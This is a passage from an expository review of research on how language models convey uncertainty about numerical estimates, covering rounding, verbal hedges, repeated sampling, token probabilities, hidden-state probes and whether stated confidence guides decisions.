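Comparisons over time have a similar problem, because companies keep replacing their models. When Anesti and colleagues left the price information out of the prompt, OpenAI models gave inflation figures about 3 percentage points higher for each year later they were released. The models were all asked about the same month, so a researcher tracking the answers would have recorded a change in the models as a change in opinion.

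Manski and Molinari's method looks more suitable because it uses many answers from one respondent. But it infers the rounding unit from the finest of those answers, which works badly with a model that a researcher can question indefinitely. Suppose a model gives a number such as 37 or 62 in 5% of its answers, at random. The chance of at least one such answer is 64% after 20 answers and over 99% after 100. One is enough for the original rule to treat all of the model's answers on the topic as exact to the nearest point. The newer rule requires two, but the chance of that after 100 answers is still 96%, so the estimated unit would depend mainly on how many questions the researcher asked.

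The reasons for rounding also differ between people and models. An unsure person can save effort by settling for 40,000, but a model that writes one digit at a time takes as many steps to write 40,000 as 38,612. Models also don't get embarrassed about being wrong, so they lack some of the pressures that push unsure people toward round numbers.

There is still reason to expect a link between rounding and uncertainty in models, because they learn from text by people who round when they are unsure. Models could reproduce this pattern without having the same motives. A model whose training text repeats a town's census figure many times may be able to give it in full, while one trained only on vague descriptions of the town may give a round number like 40,000. Rounding would then help distinguish recalled figures from guesses.

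A model that is unsure of a number could just as easily give an exact figure as a round one. Encyclopedias give exact populations for almost every town, even obscure ones. A model that has learned this format but not the figure might invent something like 38,472. Its most precise answers could then include some of its worst guesses. Experiments are needed to show which tendency is stronger, and the answer may differ between populations, driving times and inflation rates.

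### A direct test

None of the results above compares the rounding of a model's factual estimates with how much the model has learned about the subject. A researcher could make this comparison by asking for the populations of 1,000 towns that range from famous to obscure, all with between 10,000 and 99,999 inhabitants so that every true figure has five digits. Every question would use the same wording, temperature and reply format. The model would reply with only a number, because written calculations can produce precise-looking results from rough guesses.

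Asking the model about each town 50 times would reveal the rounding unit, which a single answer can't. If the answers include 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 but nothing in between, the unit is probably 10,000. If they also include 38,000 and 43,000, it is probably 1,000. A researcher could define the unit as the largest step that evenly divides at least 90% of the answers. If rounding reflects uncertainty, the unit should be larger for towns where the model's answers vary more and where they are further from the census figure.

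However, rounding also changes the spread and error of the answers. If the well-informed model in the invented-town example rounded to the nearest 10,000, it would answer 40,000 about 99% of the time, and its answers would have almost no spread. A model that rounds coarsely would therefore look more certain than it is. Rounding also adds some error, so coarse answers would tend to be less accurate even if how coarsely a model rounds were unrelated to how much it knows.

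A researcher can avoid this problem by collecting a separate set of answers to a prompt that asks for the population to the nearest inhabitant, measuring spread and error in those answers, and comparing both with the rounding in the ordinary answers. Asking for exact figures might change the estimates themselves, so it would be worth checking that the two sets have similar medians.

A further experiment could show whether knowledge causes the difference. Half of the prompts would include the town's exact population from a census 20 years earlier, and the other half would include the exact population of an unrelated town. Both figures would have five digits, but only the first would help much with the estimate. If less uncertainty leads to less rounding, the model should round less mainly when it is given the figure for the right town. If the model just copies the precision of nearby numbers,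 as the GPT-5.4 models may have done after searching the web, both figures should have the same effect.

The 50 answers about a town all draw on the same knowledge, so they count as one observation for this comparison, and the strength of the evidence depends on the number of towns. A clear relationship across 1,000 towns could still be too weak to help someone who has asked about only one. To test whether it helps, the researcher would need to predict the error for towns left out of the analysis, and measure how much more accurate the predictions are when they use rounding as well as the size of the estimate.

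## Hedges around a number: what models write and how they read them

Rounding is at best an indirect sign of doubt, but a model can also express doubt in words, by hedging either the number or the whole claim. "About 40,000" means that the true figure is probably close to 40,000, while "I think it's 40,000" means that the claim may be completely wrong. Most research on language models concerns hedges on claims, because the test questions usually ask for names and other facts rather than quantities.

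### Wrong answers without a hedge

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) examined how often models hedge without being asked to. The researchers put 142 factual questions to five models with public weights, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a clear version and a vague one. For example, the clear version of one question named Geronimo and asked which tribe he was a chief of, while the vague version referred only to "this chief". Two of the researchers classed the wording of each answer as hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") or in between.

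The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge did carry some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones. But the models hedged so rarely that 75.3% of their wrong answers had no hedge.

Sadi and colleagues summarize this with a measure called AUROC. Suppose someone picks one wrong answer and one right answer at random and bets that the more hedged one is wrong, tossing a coin if they are equally hedged. The AUROC is the share of these bets the person would win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the rates above, only the wrong answer is hedged in about 22% of pairs, only the right one is hedged in about 8%, and the other 70% are ties. The person would win the first 22% and half of the ties, or about 57% of the bets. The study's AUROC, calculated with all three classes of wording, is 0.56.

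The vague questions left out necessary information, which was a clear reason for doubt. In about a third of cases, the models requested that information or declined to answer. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the clear questions. Yet they hedged 27% of their wrong answers to vague questions and 22% of those to clear ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers to vague questions mentioned the missing context or the assumption behind the answer. A user who asks for the population of Springfield without naming the state might therefore get a confident figure for one of the many Springfields.

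The 75.3% figure probably overstates how plainly the models answered. Sadi and colleagues grouped "likely" with plain statements in their middle class, so some of the "unhedged" answers contained a weak hedge. The models were also told to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged extra words. Across the five models, the share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 to 83% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

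A March 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review, described by Ulmer and colleagues, gave a similar result. The test gave chatbots short extracts from news articles and asked them to identify each article, including its headline, publisher and date. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, but it hedged only 7.5% of its answers and never declined to answer.

### From names to numbers

These results don't carry over directly to numerical estimates, because a number can be wrong by a little or a lot, while a name is usually just right or wrong. If a town has 38,612 inhabitants, an answer of 40,000 is off by less than 4% and doesn't need the same warning as an answer of 90,000. A study of numerical hedges would have to compare them with the size of the error or the spread of the model's answers, instead of counting right and wrong answers.

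The hedges that Sadi and colleagues give as examples also all apply to claims. "About" doesn't work before a name like Geronimo, but people constantly put it before quantities, even when they know the exact figure. Models that learned from such text may do the same. If so, "about" would be more common than "I think" and would have the same weakness as round numbers.

The findings are most relevant to numbers given without a hedge. If models seldom warn that a name might be wrong, there is little reason to think that a model is sure of a number like 38,472 just because it gives no warning.

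### Why training may favor plain answers

Sadi and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Nature, 2026). Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that doesn't know an answer but has a 20% chance of guessing it earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying so. Developers who select models by such scores will end up with models that guess.

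Taking points away for wrong answers would discourage guesses that are unlikely to be right. If a wrong answer lost a quarter of a point, a guess with a 20% chance of being right would earn 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 points on average, the same as declining to answer. A guess with a lower chance would lose points on average.

This argument is a better explanation of why models guess than of why they don't hedge. A grader who only checks the figure will give "40,000, though I'm not sure" the same mark as "40,000". Accuracy scores therefore give models no reason either to hedge or to avoid hedging.

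Ulmer and colleagues describe a more direct pressure, which comes from training on human preferences. Most chatbots go through this training after learning from large amounts of text. In a common form, people compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly. Ulmer and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues, who found that reward models rated plain statements higher than statements with words such as "certainly", and gave negative ratings to statements with words that expressed doubt. A chatbot trained on those ratings would learn to leave out both kinds of words.

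The example conversations from which models learn to follow instructions may add to this. Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of certainty and doubt in four collections of such conversations. Expressions of certainty were more common in three of them, but many of the words counted can express either certainty or doubt, depending on context.

They also found that models' hedging depends on the social situation. They asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions and told them to play roles such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models expressed their certainty in either words or numbers, or not at all. In strict hierarchies, they almost always expressed it, often in both words and numbers. The models had the same information about the answers in every role, so the difference must come from what they had learned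 about how people speak to their superiors.

People also hedge out of politeness, but each person tends to hedge fairly consistently, and listeners can take the situation into account. Ulmer and colleagues argue that models lack this consistency and should also adapt their hedges to the user and explain why they are unsure. An explanation would be especially useful with numbers. For example, a reader who sees "About 40,000, based on a census from 20 years ago" knows what might be wrong with the figure and how to check it.

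### Whether hedges match the model's own confidence

A model might use "probably" differently from people but still use it for a definite level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. To measure a model's confidence in a statement, they asked the same question several more times and calculated the share of new answers that didn't contradict the statement. For each hedge, they averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which the model used it. If a model wrote "I think" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, its value for "I think" would be 0.7.

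These values were fairly stable within one set of questions. When Liu and Cohan used them to predict the model's confidence on similar questions, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. On different kinds of questions, the average error was 0.12 to 0.29. For many models, the same hedge also had a higher value on sets of questions that were easier for them, so "probably" can express more confidence about one topic than about another.

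Different hedges also had similar values. Within a set of questions, their standard deviation was only 8% to 29% of their average. For example, if the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 20% of that, a typical hedge is 0.14 from the average. Values this close together can barely distinguish "possibly", "probably" and "almost certainly".

For most models, readers can learn more from whether there is a hedge than from which hedge it is. Liu and Cohan compared how each model ranked its hedges on different sets of questions, and they included sentences without any hedge as a category of their own. With that category, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they left it out, the correlations fell to 0.27 and 0.39. The ranking of a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, stayed as consistent as before.

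### Repairs by prompting and fine-tuning

Two methods are meant to make models' words match their confidence. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, add instructions that describe the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning collects ten answers from the model to each training question, measures how well they agree, and adds a matching hedge to each answer. For example, an answer that agrees with 60% of the others gets "likely", and one that agrees with 85% gets "very likely". The model then learns to write such hedged answers itself.

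Both groups grade the match with a score from 0 to 1. Another model judges how decisive each answer sounds, also from 0 to 1, and the answer's score is

1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

The overall score gives equal weight to every level of confidence, from answers the model hardly ever repeats to answers it always repeats.

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. Without instructions to express uncertainty, most scored about 0.5 or less. MetaFaith raised the average by up to 0.30, and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request to express uncertainty. Human judges preferred its answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning raised the scores of three models from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79 when the hedges were part of the sentence. The largest model's accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

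These gains are harder to interpret than they look, because a model can score above 0.5 even if its words are unrelated to its confidence. Eikema and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of such a model, which is true of one that always sounds completely sure, because its average gap is 0.5. But a model that wrote "there's a 50% chance" about every answer would have an average gap of only 0.25, and would score 0.75 without distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

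| Way of answering | Score |
|---|---|
| Always completely sure (calculated) | 0.50 |
| Hedges picked at random from the whole scale (calculated) | 0.67 |
| Always the same hedge, understood as 50% (calculated) | 0.75 |
| Four models, simple request to express uncertainty | 0.51–0.60 |
| The same four models with MetaFaith | 0.63–0.75 |
| Three models before fine-tuning | 0.52–0.53 |
| The same three models after Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.71–0.79 |

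The measured scores in the table all come from PopQA, a set of trivia questions. None of the four models with MetaFaith beats the model that always gives the same hedge. MetaFaith may have made them better at recognizing which answers are doubtful, or it may mostly have made them sound less sure of everything. Liu and Cohan's results point toward the second possibility. When they gave four models an instruction of this kind, the confidence values of different hedges moved even closer together.

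The evidence for fine-tuning is stronger. The largest of the three fine-tuned models used the whole range of hedges, from "impossible" to "certain", and scored 0.78. It would have scored about 0.63 if it had used each hedge just as often but assigned them to answers at random, so it must have learned to some extent which hedges fit which answers.

However, a reader could easily mistake the model's best guess for a denial. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley was the director. It described more than half of its answers as impossible or almost impossible. Eikema and colleagues also point out that their method can't help when a model is confidently wrong, because if it gives the same false answer every time, the matching hedge is "certain".

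### What a matching hedge would mean for a number

The 932 questions in Eikema and colleagues' main test ask for people, birthplaces and occupations, so none has a numerical answer. Both methods would have trouble with numbers, because they measure confidence by how often answers contradict each other. Two different names for a director usually contradict each other, but it isn't clear whether population figures of 40,000 and 41,000 do.

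Suppose two population figures count as agreeing if they are within 5% of each other. For the model that is well informed about the invented town, about 68% of answers would agree with 40,000, so the matching hedge would be "likely". For the poorly informed model, only about 5% would agree, so the fine-tuned answer would be that a population of 40,000 is "impossible", even though 40,000 is that model's own median estimate. With a tolerance of 20%, the hedges would be "certain" for the well-informed model and "unlikely" for the other.

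A hedge on the claim makes sense for a number only if the reader knows how close the number must be to count as correct. A hedge on the value, such as "very roughly 40,000", doesn't imply that the best estimate is impossible, but the reader still can't tell whether the true figure could be 30,000 or 100,000.

### From words to percentages

Models also have to interpret other people's hedges, for example when they summarize a report. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly et al., 2024) compared how 94 people and ten models translate 14 expressions, such as "likely" and "almost certain", into percentages. In a typical question, Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets, and the respondent estimates how probable Maria thinks this is. Respondents can't know whether the boss has two pets, so their answers should depend only on the word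 "likely".

Seven of the ten models agreed with the most common human answers better than an individual person typically did. GPT-4's average percentage for an expression was within 5 points of the human average, while the smallest models did little better than random answers. The models' percentages also varied less than people's. People differ a lot in how they use these words. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which "possible" stood for anything from 17% to 89%, averaging 42%. A model can therefore match the average and still misjudge what a particular writer meant.

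The models did worse when Belem and colleagues repeated the test with statements that were clearly true or false, such as a claim about the capital of Peru. The question was still how sure the speaker was, so the truth of the statement shouldn't have mattered. But six of the better models gave percentages averaging 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, a much larger difference than people showed. For the word "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. The bias persisted with 400 further statements and at a higher temperature.

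The topic of a passage can also affect how models describe uncertainty. In June 2024, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages with the same structure, both reporting that scientists considered something "probable". When the topic was human-caused climate change, the headline said that scientists "conclude" it. When the topic was a link between vaccines and autism, the headline mentioned only a "possible link". Neither headline conveys how sure the scientists in the passage were, though most readers would prefer the second to a confident headline about vaccines and autism.

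All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be less biased. If the bias persists, it could also distort reports of numerical estimates. A model that estimates a town's population at 40,000 might weaken a surveyor's statement that the town "probably" has more than 60,000 inhabitants.

Neither this study nor the others in this section tests whether models read round and exact numbers differently, but the same design would work for that. A model could read that Maria believes an invented town has 40,000 inhabitants, or 39,872, or about 40,000, and then say how probable Maria thinks it is that the true figure is within 1,000 of hers. If models reason as Krifka expects listeners to, they should give a lower probability for 40,000 than for 39,872. It would be harder to decide whether this result was humanlike, because people treat round numbers as approximate in some experiments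 but hardly do so in others.

### From percentages to words

A model has to turn numbers into words when it explains another program's forecast. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on this task, including GPT-5.4. Each model saw 100 simulated predictions of the probability of an event, such as a flood or a case of cancer. For each prediction, it chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven phrases for how uncertain the prediction was.

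The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same predictions again. But their choices often contradicted the order of the numbers, for example by using a stronger phrase for a lower probability. They were considerably worse at describing uncertainty than likelihood. The context also affected their choices. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave the models summary figures instead of the 100 predictions, the context mattered less, but the phrases still didn't match the numbers well, so difficulty with the statistics can't be the whole explanation.

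The poor results on uncertainty may be partly due to how the study measured it. Each set of predictions came from a distribution with a setting that works like the number of observations behind a forecast, and the scoring was based on models using more certain phrases as this number rose. But the spread of the predictions also depends on the probability they center on. The standard deviation is about 1.4 percentage points for predictions centered near 5% with a setting of 250, and about 1.6 points for predictions centered near 45% with a setting of 950. A model that judged certainty by the spread would rate the first set slightly more certain, which would be scored as a mistake.

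The standard deviations were also all quite small, at most about 7 points. A person might therefore describe every prediction as "somewhat certain", but a model that did so would have lost marks for using too few phrases. The results on likelihood are easier to interpret because those phrases only had to follow the order of the probabilities.

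## The distribution behind a model's single answer

A single answer shows a model's rounding and hedges, but not the probabilities the model gave to the other numbers it could have written. If these probabilities reflect the model's uncertainty, a reader could learn more from them than from how the number is written. Researchers can estimate them by sampling many answers to the same question, calculate them from the token probabilities, or try to predict them from the model's internal state before it writes anything.

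### Asking the same question many times

Repeated sampling works even when a company doesn't release token probabilities, but the result depends on the temperature. Dividing the model's scores by a temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at a temperature of 2 they become 47%, 33% and 19%. Only a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, so it is the natural setting for measuring spread. Even at a temperature of zero, repeated answers can differ slightly, as Fong, Gui and Yang (2026) point out in *Modeling Story Expectations*.

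A researcher can turn the answers into a distribution by sorting them by size. With 50 answers, the median lies between the 25th and the 26th, and dropping the five lowest and the five highest leaves the middle 80%. If repeated answers followed the predictive distributions, the range of this middle 80% would distinguish the two models of the invented town, even though they have the same median.

The ends of such a range are less certain than its middle. With 50 answers from the poorly informed model, the median would typically vary by chance between 35,000 and 46,000, or about 15% either way. The lower end of the range would vary between about 12,000 and 17,500, or about 20%. Fong and colleagues also settled on 50 samples when they used a model to generate possible continuations of stories, because taking more samples changed the results little.

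*Probing LLM World Models* (2025) tested whether repeated answers contain a better estimate than a single one. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues asked ten models how many marbles, M&M's or quarters would fill containers such as a measuring cup or a shot glass. For each of the 15 questions, they collected 30 answers at temperature 1, each with written reasoning, and one answer at temperature 0. The table gives the average error as a multiple of the true value for five of the models and for a group of people.

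| | Median of the answers | Most common answer | Mean of the answers | Single answer at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,588 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.49 | 1.40 | 4,556 | 29.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.6 | 1,155 | 10,005 | 1,593 |
| People | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |

The median had the smallest error for all ten models. A few absurdly large answers can make the mean far too high, and a single answer may be one of them, but they hardly move the median. The median also did at least as well as the other methods on questions about events in 2024, such as how many vehicles Ford would sell in the second quarter, and on Kamala Harris's vote share in each state. Its advantage was less consistent in a further test on the 2025 German election.

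However, a model that answered "zero" to every question would have an error of 1. Only five of the ten models had a median error below 1, and GPT-4's was equal to it. The measure favors low guesses because an underestimate can't be off by more than the true value, while an overestimate can be off by any amount.

The results suggest that a model's single answer is often not its best possible estimate. They don't show that the spread of the answers indicates how far off that estimate is. Chuang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how much the answers varied and how much the median helped, but they did not report whether the answers varied more when the median was further from the truth. People in a crowd also make different mistakes for different reasons, whereas all 30 answers come from one model. If its training text led it to underestimate the size of marbles, taking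 the median of more answers would not correct the error.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Repeated answers can agree closely and still be far from the truth. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers of particular companies on particular dates and rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They made three separate calls to the model for each of 6,075 survey responses and compared each rating with the one the real officer had given.

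About 96% of the variance in the model's ratings was between survey responses, and about 4% was between calls with the same prompt. The standard deviation of the three ratings for each prompt averaged 2.22 points. The standard deviation is the better measure of spread because the 96% also depends on how much the companies and dates differ. With only similar companies from a single year, that percentage would have been lower even if the variation between calls were the same.

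The ratings were much further from those of the real officers. They explained about 27% of the variance in the officers' answers, a correlation of 0.52. Given the averages and standard deviations that Graham and colleagues report, this implies that the model typically missed the real answer by about 17 points. A 90% interval based on a standard deviation of 2.22 would extend only 3.7 points either side of the model's rating. If the errors follow a bell curve, the interval would contain the real answer less than a fifth of the time.

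Some of the error was unavoidable, since two officers at similar companies may feel differently about the economy for personal reasons. But if the model had allowed for this, its answers would have varied widely across repeated calls, and they didn't.

One explanation is that the model gives its best estimate on every call instead of drawing a value from its predictive distribution. A forecaster who always reports the median will give the same number each time, however unsure they are. The difference between new and returning respondents fits this explanation. The model's ratings varied about 90% as much from person to person as the real ones for officers whose earlier answers were in the prompt, but only 26% as much for first-time respondents. A sensible forecaster who knows little about the people in a group will predict close to the average for each of them, so the predictions will vary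 less.

The same could be true of the simulated survey respondents who nearly all gave the same inflation figure. Repeated sampling measures uncertainty only if the model answers by drawing from the possible values. If it has learned to give a summary such as the median, its answers will bunch together whether or not it has good information.

### Probabilities of the digits

Token probabilities show the same distribution without sampling error. Suppose a model writes one digit at a time and the answer has five digits. One calculation gives the probabilities of the nine possible first digits, and nine more give the probabilities of the second digit after each of them. Multiplying the probability of each first digit by that of each second digit after it gives the probabilities of 90 ranges of 1,000 numbers, such as 38,000 to 38,999. Adding these up from the lowest range shows which range contains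 any given percentile. Researchers have turned such probabilities into intervals in FermiEval, an estimation test discussed in the next section.

These probabilities describe exactly how likely the model is to write each value, but they may not match how likely each value is to be true. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested this with prompts that determine the correct probabilities. In one example, someone blindly draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model must complete the sentence with the marble's color. Red should have a probability of about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

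Across all the marble questions, GPT-4o's probabilities were off by an average of about 28 percentage points. Always giving the more numerous color 100% would have been off by about 33 points, and always giving it 70% would have been off by about 11. None of the 12 models did as well as the 70% rule, either on marbles or on similar problems about trees and people.

Irrelevant details also affected the models' answers. GPT-4o mini often chose the color that came first in the prompt, regardless of the numbers, while Llama 3.1 8B tended to choose the second. Changing one of the colors to white could make a model switch from the more numerous color to the first one listed.

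In another task, the model had to pick a whole number at random from a short range. The correct probabilities were on average as spread out as 4.8 equally likely numbers, but GPT-4o's were only as spread out as about 2.5. Instruction tuning seems to cause much of this narrowing. Lovering and colleagues tested eight of the models with and without it, and the averages imply that the untuned versions spread their probabilities slightly too widely, while the tuned versions concentrated them far too much.

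A model that normally answers questions might treat the sentence as a request for its best guess and name the more likely color. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling the tuned models to match their probabilities to the numbers in the prompt, but the models may not have been able to do so. GPT-4o can presumably work out that 99 out of 197 is about 50%, so the result reflects its token probabilities more than its arithmetic.

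All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the questions involve chance rather than missing knowledge. A model could be bad at imitating a draw from a bag and still assign sensible probabilities to the possible populations of an obscure town. But the results show that we cannot assume token probabilities are calibrated.

### Reading the spread before the answer

Before a model writes the first digit, it has processed the question into long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict something from these numbers. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained probes to predict the distribution of answers a model would give if sampled many times.

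The researchers mainly used Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023 that writes numbers one digit at a time. The model saw a series of 3 to 40 numbers, such as points on a noisy wave, and had to predict the next one. For each series, the researchers sampled 100 answers at temperature 1 and saved the hidden states from the model's last eight layers at the end of the prompt. The probe first estimates the answer's order of magnitude, such as tens or thousands, and then its value within that order. Without this step, errors on the largest numbers would dominate the training.

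The probe predicted the order of magnitude correctly more than 90% of the time. For series with values between −1 and 1, its predictions of the model's mean and median answers had a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 for using the average of the series. The error was higher, at 0.015, for predicting the model's answer at a temperature of zero, possibly because that answer depends on the digit-by-digit choices as well as on the overall distribution.

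A second kind of probe predicted the spread by estimating seven percentiles, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th. Its training penalized overestimates and underestimates differently, like the penalty that made the 90th percentile the best answer for the invented town. For the 95th percentile, the penalty for an estimate that was too low was 19 times the penalty for one that was too high by the same amount. The resulting 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's sampled answers.

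The probes worked less well on unfamiliar data. Piskorz and colleagues also collected about 45,000 real series from 31 datasets, including ones on airline passengers and births.

| Training data for the probe | Test data | Sampled answers inside the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial series | Artificial series | about 91% |
| Real series from all datasets | Other series from the same datasets | 88.5% |
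| Real series from most datasets | Series from the remaining datasets | 82.1% |
| Artificial series | Real series | 67.7% |

All these percentages describe the model's own answers, not the true next values in the series. If the model's answers fell between 30 and 40 nine times out of ten, a perfect probe would give that range even if the true value were 60. Only the probe's point predictions were compared with the true values. They were about as accurate as the mean of 20 to 25 sampled answers and more accurate than those of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method. The probe can therefore replace sampling and use less computation, but any overprecision in the samples would also appear in its estimates.

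The sampling settings also affect what the probe learns. The researchers sampled each digit with a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely digits, so the answers varied somewhat less than they would have under the model's full probabilities. A higher temperature would have produced wider distributions, and the probe would have learned to predict wider intervals from the same hidden states.

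It is also unclear whether the probe reads an estimate of uncertainty that the model has already made. The hidden states contain information about the series, so the probe might have learned that jagged series lead to varied answers. Training the same probe directly on the numbers in the series would help settle this. If that probe predicted the spread of answers equally well, the hidden states would add nothing to the prediction. Testing the hidden-state probe on questions about town populations would also help, because those prompts contain no series to analyze.

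### What the model acts on

Sampling, token probabilities and probes all describe what a model is likely to write, but they may not measure what it believes. One sign that a person believes something is that it guides their decisions. For example, someone who puts the chance of a flood at 1% but pays a high price for flood insurance either doesn't believe the 1% or cares a lot about being covered.

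Researchers can compare a model's stated probabilities with its choices. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) sets up decisions that break even at a known probability. For example, paying 100 to avoid a loss of 500 is worthwhile on average if the chance of the loss is above 20%. The model's stated probability comes from five separate answers to a prompt that doesn't mention money, so that the stakes can't influence it.

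In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) first asked four models, including two versions of GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning, for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, the models diagnosed the patient as having the condition or not, or declined to decide. Suppose a model gives every patient in two groups a 30% probability of having the condition, but diagnoses it only in the first group. If a larger share of the first group turns out to have it, the model's decisions contain information missing from its stated probabilities.

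This happened for every model in all four medical areas, but the decision usually added little information. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the patient's true condition by an average of 5–6% for the GPT-5 versions and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Rounding could explain some of this. If a model's decisions depend on whether the chance is above 32% but it writes "30%" for both 31% and 34%, only its decision will differ between the two cases.

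In most cases, the models also became more likely to diagnose a condition as their stated probability rose. The chance of heart disease among all patients should equal the average of the chances in each subgroup, weighted by subgroup size, but the models' probabilities often broke this rule. Yamin and colleagues caution that passing their tests can't prove that a model holds a belief, only that its choices look like those of someone who does.

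*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. It found that weaker models changed their decisions when the researchers described the same choice differently, while the strongest hardly did. Even the weaker models' decisions varied as if they depended on degrees of belief, though the models may not have held them as probabilities.

Models are much worse at using confidence in their own answers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let ten models answer or skip difficult questions. A right answer earned one point, a skipped question earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. If a wrong answer loses 10 points, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% sure. Yet the models almost never skipped a question, however high the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions,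 GPT-5 mini stated an average confidence of 67%. When wrong answers lost 10 points or more, only 26% of its decisions to answer or skip matched its stated confidence.

All ten models scored better when the researchers themselves applied the right cutoff to the stated confidence. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. These scores are weak evidence for that, because every model's average was still below zero, and skipping every question would have earned zero without using any confidence scores.

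The medical and exam results are compatible. Yamin and colleagues allow a model to have any preferences, so a model with a strong preference for answering over skipping could still pass their tests. On the exam, the preference for answering hardly changed with the stakes. A strong model's stated probability of an illness can therefore be a fair guide to its diagnoses, even if the model's confidence in its answers has almost no effect on whether it answers.

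These studies all concern events that either happen or don't. A similar test for quantities could ask a model how many leaflets to print for the invented town, one per inhabitant. If a missing leaflet costs as much as a surplus one, the poorly informed model and the well-informed model should both print 40,000. If a missing leaflet costs nine times as much, the poorly informed model should print about 110,000 and the well-informed one about 42,600. Researchers could compare these orders with the 90th percentile of the model's repeated answers and the 90th percentile it states when asked. Whichever matched the orders better across many towns and costs would be the better candidate for the model's belief. If the model ordered 40,000 regardless of the costs, the test would support neither.

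### What a point estimate conceals

A point estimate conceals uncertainty if it leaves out information the model can provide about the estimate's likely error. The omission doesn't have to be deliberate. The information could be in repeated answers, token probabilities or hidden states that the reader doesn't see.

The spread of a model's answers can be useful even when it is much smaller than the model's errors. Suppose a model's population estimates typically vary by 5% for well-known towns and 10% for obscure ones, while its errors are 20% and 40%. The spread is a quarter of the error in both cases, so someone who had checked the model against enough known populations could multiply the spread by four to get a reasonable estimate of the error.

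If the answers instead varied by 5% for every town, multiplying that spread could not show which estimates were worse. Reporting the spread alongside the single number would not help and might make readers more confident than the errors justify. GPT-5.4's ratings for the financial officers could fit either case. They varied far too little between calls, but the reported averages don't show whether they varied more when the model was further from the real answer.

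Instruction tuning may also leave a model with useful information about its error that no longer shows in the variation between its answers. Sampling, token probabilities and a probe trained to predict the model's own answers would then fail to reveal this information. A probe trained on the model's actual errors might still find it in the hidden states. For the towns, a researcher could train such a probe using half of the census figures and test whether it predicts the size of the errors for the other half.

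## Asking models for ranges and full distributions

A user can ask a model for a range instead of inferring its uncertainty from its rounding, hedges or repeated answers. Some models now give a range without being asked. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to forecast the population of Montreal in 2027. The model gave a point forecast of about 4.76 million for the metropolitan area, with a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million. It didn't attach a probability to the range, so it isn't clear how often such ranges should contain the true figure. To measure coverage, researchers usually ask for a range with a specified probability, such as 90%.

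### Scoring a range

One score that penalizes width as well as misses is the Winkler score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. For an interval with a stated probability of 1 − α, the score is

width + (2/α) × miss

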